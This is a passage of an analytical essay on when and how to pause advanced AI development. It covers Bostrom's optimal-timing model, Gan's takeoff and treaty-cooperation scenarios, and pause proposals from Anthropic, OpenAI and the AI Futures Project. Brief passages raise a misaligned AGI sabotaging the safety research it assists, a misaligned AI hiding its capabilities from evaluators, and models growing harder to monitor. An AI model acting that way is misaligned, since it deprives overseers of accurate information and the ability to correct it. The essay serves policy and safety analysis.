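Bostrom expects safety research to speed up in this way once AGI exists. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. That makes the background risk 2.5 percent a year, as in the last row of the table.

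In his simplest model, a successful launch of superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. Launching immediately would lengthen the average life unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold falls to 33 percent.

His more detailed model lets developers pause between having AGI and deploying it fully. In one version, AGI is available immediately and safety research reduces the risk at these rates:

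| Period after AGI becomes available | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next 5 years | 5% |
| After that | 2% |

According to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. When developers can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to reach it quickly and then pause before launch, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if AGI would otherwise be five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent, developers should build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than they would have.

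The model's recommended pauses end exactly when its assumed periods of fast progress end, so their length is largely an assumption. They also leave a lot of risk, since an initial risk of 50 percent falls only to about 26 percent after 1.3 years. Launching at that point is still the best option in the model, because with further waiting, more of the people now alive would lose their chance of a long life than would gain from the extra safety.

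Bostrom gives several reasons to expect fast progress on safety once AGI is available. Researchers, who until then can study only weaker systems, can run the real one under controlled conditions, try changes on it, increase its abilities gradually and have it help with the work. Progress then slows as they use up the easier ideas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar case for current models. In a September 2026 essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he called them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI can go wrong. He thought one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

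Evidence also suggests that safety progress may not surge while AI is near human level. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). A misaligned AGI might also sabotage the safety research it was helping with.

Gan's 18-month scenario favours an early pause and Bostrom's model a late one, for two reasons. Gan's main scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff, whereas Bostrom expects it to be most productive just after AGI arrives. They also differ on state risk. In Gan's model, an AI near the level of top experts is extremely dangerous every month it is in use. Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, when researchers would still have the AI under tight control. Whether a late pause is wise therefore depends largely on whether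 people can contain such an AI while studying it.

Bostrom adds that developers should not fix the length of a pause in advance if tests can give them information about the danger. In one of his scenarios, deciding when to launch based on test results lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. A pause could also do harm. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research could move into secret or military projects, and computing power could build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards.

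### Whose lives the calculation counts

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out all future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that they matter enormously. The table for Binder's rule shows the effect of this omission. At the same rate of safety progress, the wait is about nine years if background risk includes the ordinary deaths of living people, and about 38 years if it includes only threats to humanity as a whole, at 0.1 percent a year.

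Häggström also argues that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life that came with even a 1 percent chance of AI killing everyone in 2030. He considers it elitist not to mention consent, and believes at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

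In a discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not think considering only the interests of living people is the right way to settle the question all things considered. He sees those interests as one part of a reasonable view and finds it useful to analyse one part at a time. One critic objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another participant answered that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

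Bostrom's reply is reasonable as a defence of the research, but it means nobody should read his recommended pauses as policy advice. Häggström's criticism applies more to the advice to hurry towards AGI than to the advice to pause afterwards. Someone who gave future generations more weight would still want to use any period of fast safety progress, and make the pause longer.

### Recognising when to stop

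All these calculations assume that people know how far AI has got. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI covers a quarter of the whole distance in the last month, so the results of a month-long test would already be far out of date. Amodei has said that if his company had AI equivalent to a country of geniuses, everyone in the room would know it. Häggström disagrees, because a misaligned AI might hide how capable it was.

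Amodei's own proposal partly avoids this problem. In November 2026 he asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a government agency could extend the wait, and that Anthropic already makes its own new frontier models wait 14 days, except for safety work. The wait begins when a company has a new model, so nobody has to decide whether AI has matched people. But somebody still has to define "much stronger", and a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, which would make the rule harder to avoid.

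The wait may be too short to matter much. If companies trained four much stronger models during takeoff, the waits would total 8 to 12 months, and the companies could keep doing research with their older models during them. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter version, in which companies use only nine-month-old models for AI research. Gan finds that if the leading country has no rival, such a lag lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe only from 75 to 68 percent. If a rival is racing behind it, the lag raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 87 percent, because it slows the leader most in the late, dangerous part of takeoff and lets the rival catch up then. A shorter wait would probably have smaller effects in both cases.

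Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Congressman Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei's position depends on careful management and moderate caution being able to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If they cannot, a slowdown of a few months will not be enough.

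OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman accept that applying the criteria will take judgement. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity and other tests. Since perplexity doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, AI could pass the intended limit before anyone noticed.

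Their first limit would depend mainly on whether people can monitor a model's behaviour. Developers can start testing that now, without deciding how a model compares with people. But Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he expects AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that progress could then outpace monitoring. If he is right, companies have very little time to agree on a number.

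Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, has the most ambitious stopping point. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. According to Gan's summary, both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs take place only where inspectors can check them.

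Top-expert level is hard to recognise because AI's skills are uneven. Waiting to pause until the weakest important skill reaches that level may be too late, but a pause triggered by the first skills to reach it should arguably have begun already. The plan's creators now think that top-expert-dominating AI may well arrive before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown, so AI could pass the stopping point before the two countries sign the agreement.

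### Less time to respond as a pause goes on

A company or country that pauses alone may fall behind. Anthropic conceded this in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, and argued that several leading laboratories would have to agree on what starts and ends a pause. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa went too far when he gave a slowdown "zero chance" on the grounds that some competitors would never take part. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has since put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports. But both companies acted voluntarily, and Anthropic's delay is far shorter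 than a year.

An agreement between countries would also get harder to keep over time, because computing power keeps growing during a pause. In Gan's example, a country six months behind gets most of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less to learn, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If both countries agree to pause but the follower secretly starts again, then the later it starts, the more chips it has and the sooner it catches up. The visible gap stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover the secret project and respond.

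Gan then works out whether both countries would keep to the agreement. Each gets an imagined payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1 from an open race. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, a secret advance is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5, about the same as cooperating, so neither country gains by cheating. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent.

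| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Faster inspection costs more, and in the example neither country will pay for inspectors who find a secret project in less than 18 months on average, because that would cost more than cooperation is worth. Cooperation therefore lasts only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

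The payoffs and costs are invented, and Gan presents the dates as illustrations. Other assumptions shorten or prevent the pause. If computing doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the countries never agree unless monitoring is cheaper. Even when cooperation holds, the inspections only remove the incentive to cheat, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

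The length of takeoff hardly affects the result, since cooperation lasts until month 19.1 with a 36-month takeoff. The result depends much more on whether the danger ends when the first country reaches top-expert AI. If it does, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 79 percent if the second country still has to go through its own takeoff.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. The example assumes that both countries keep adding chips, which a treaty could forbid. Inspectors under Plan A would already be counting chips. If the total stopped growing, a country that cheated late in the pause would need as long to catch up as one that cheated at the start.
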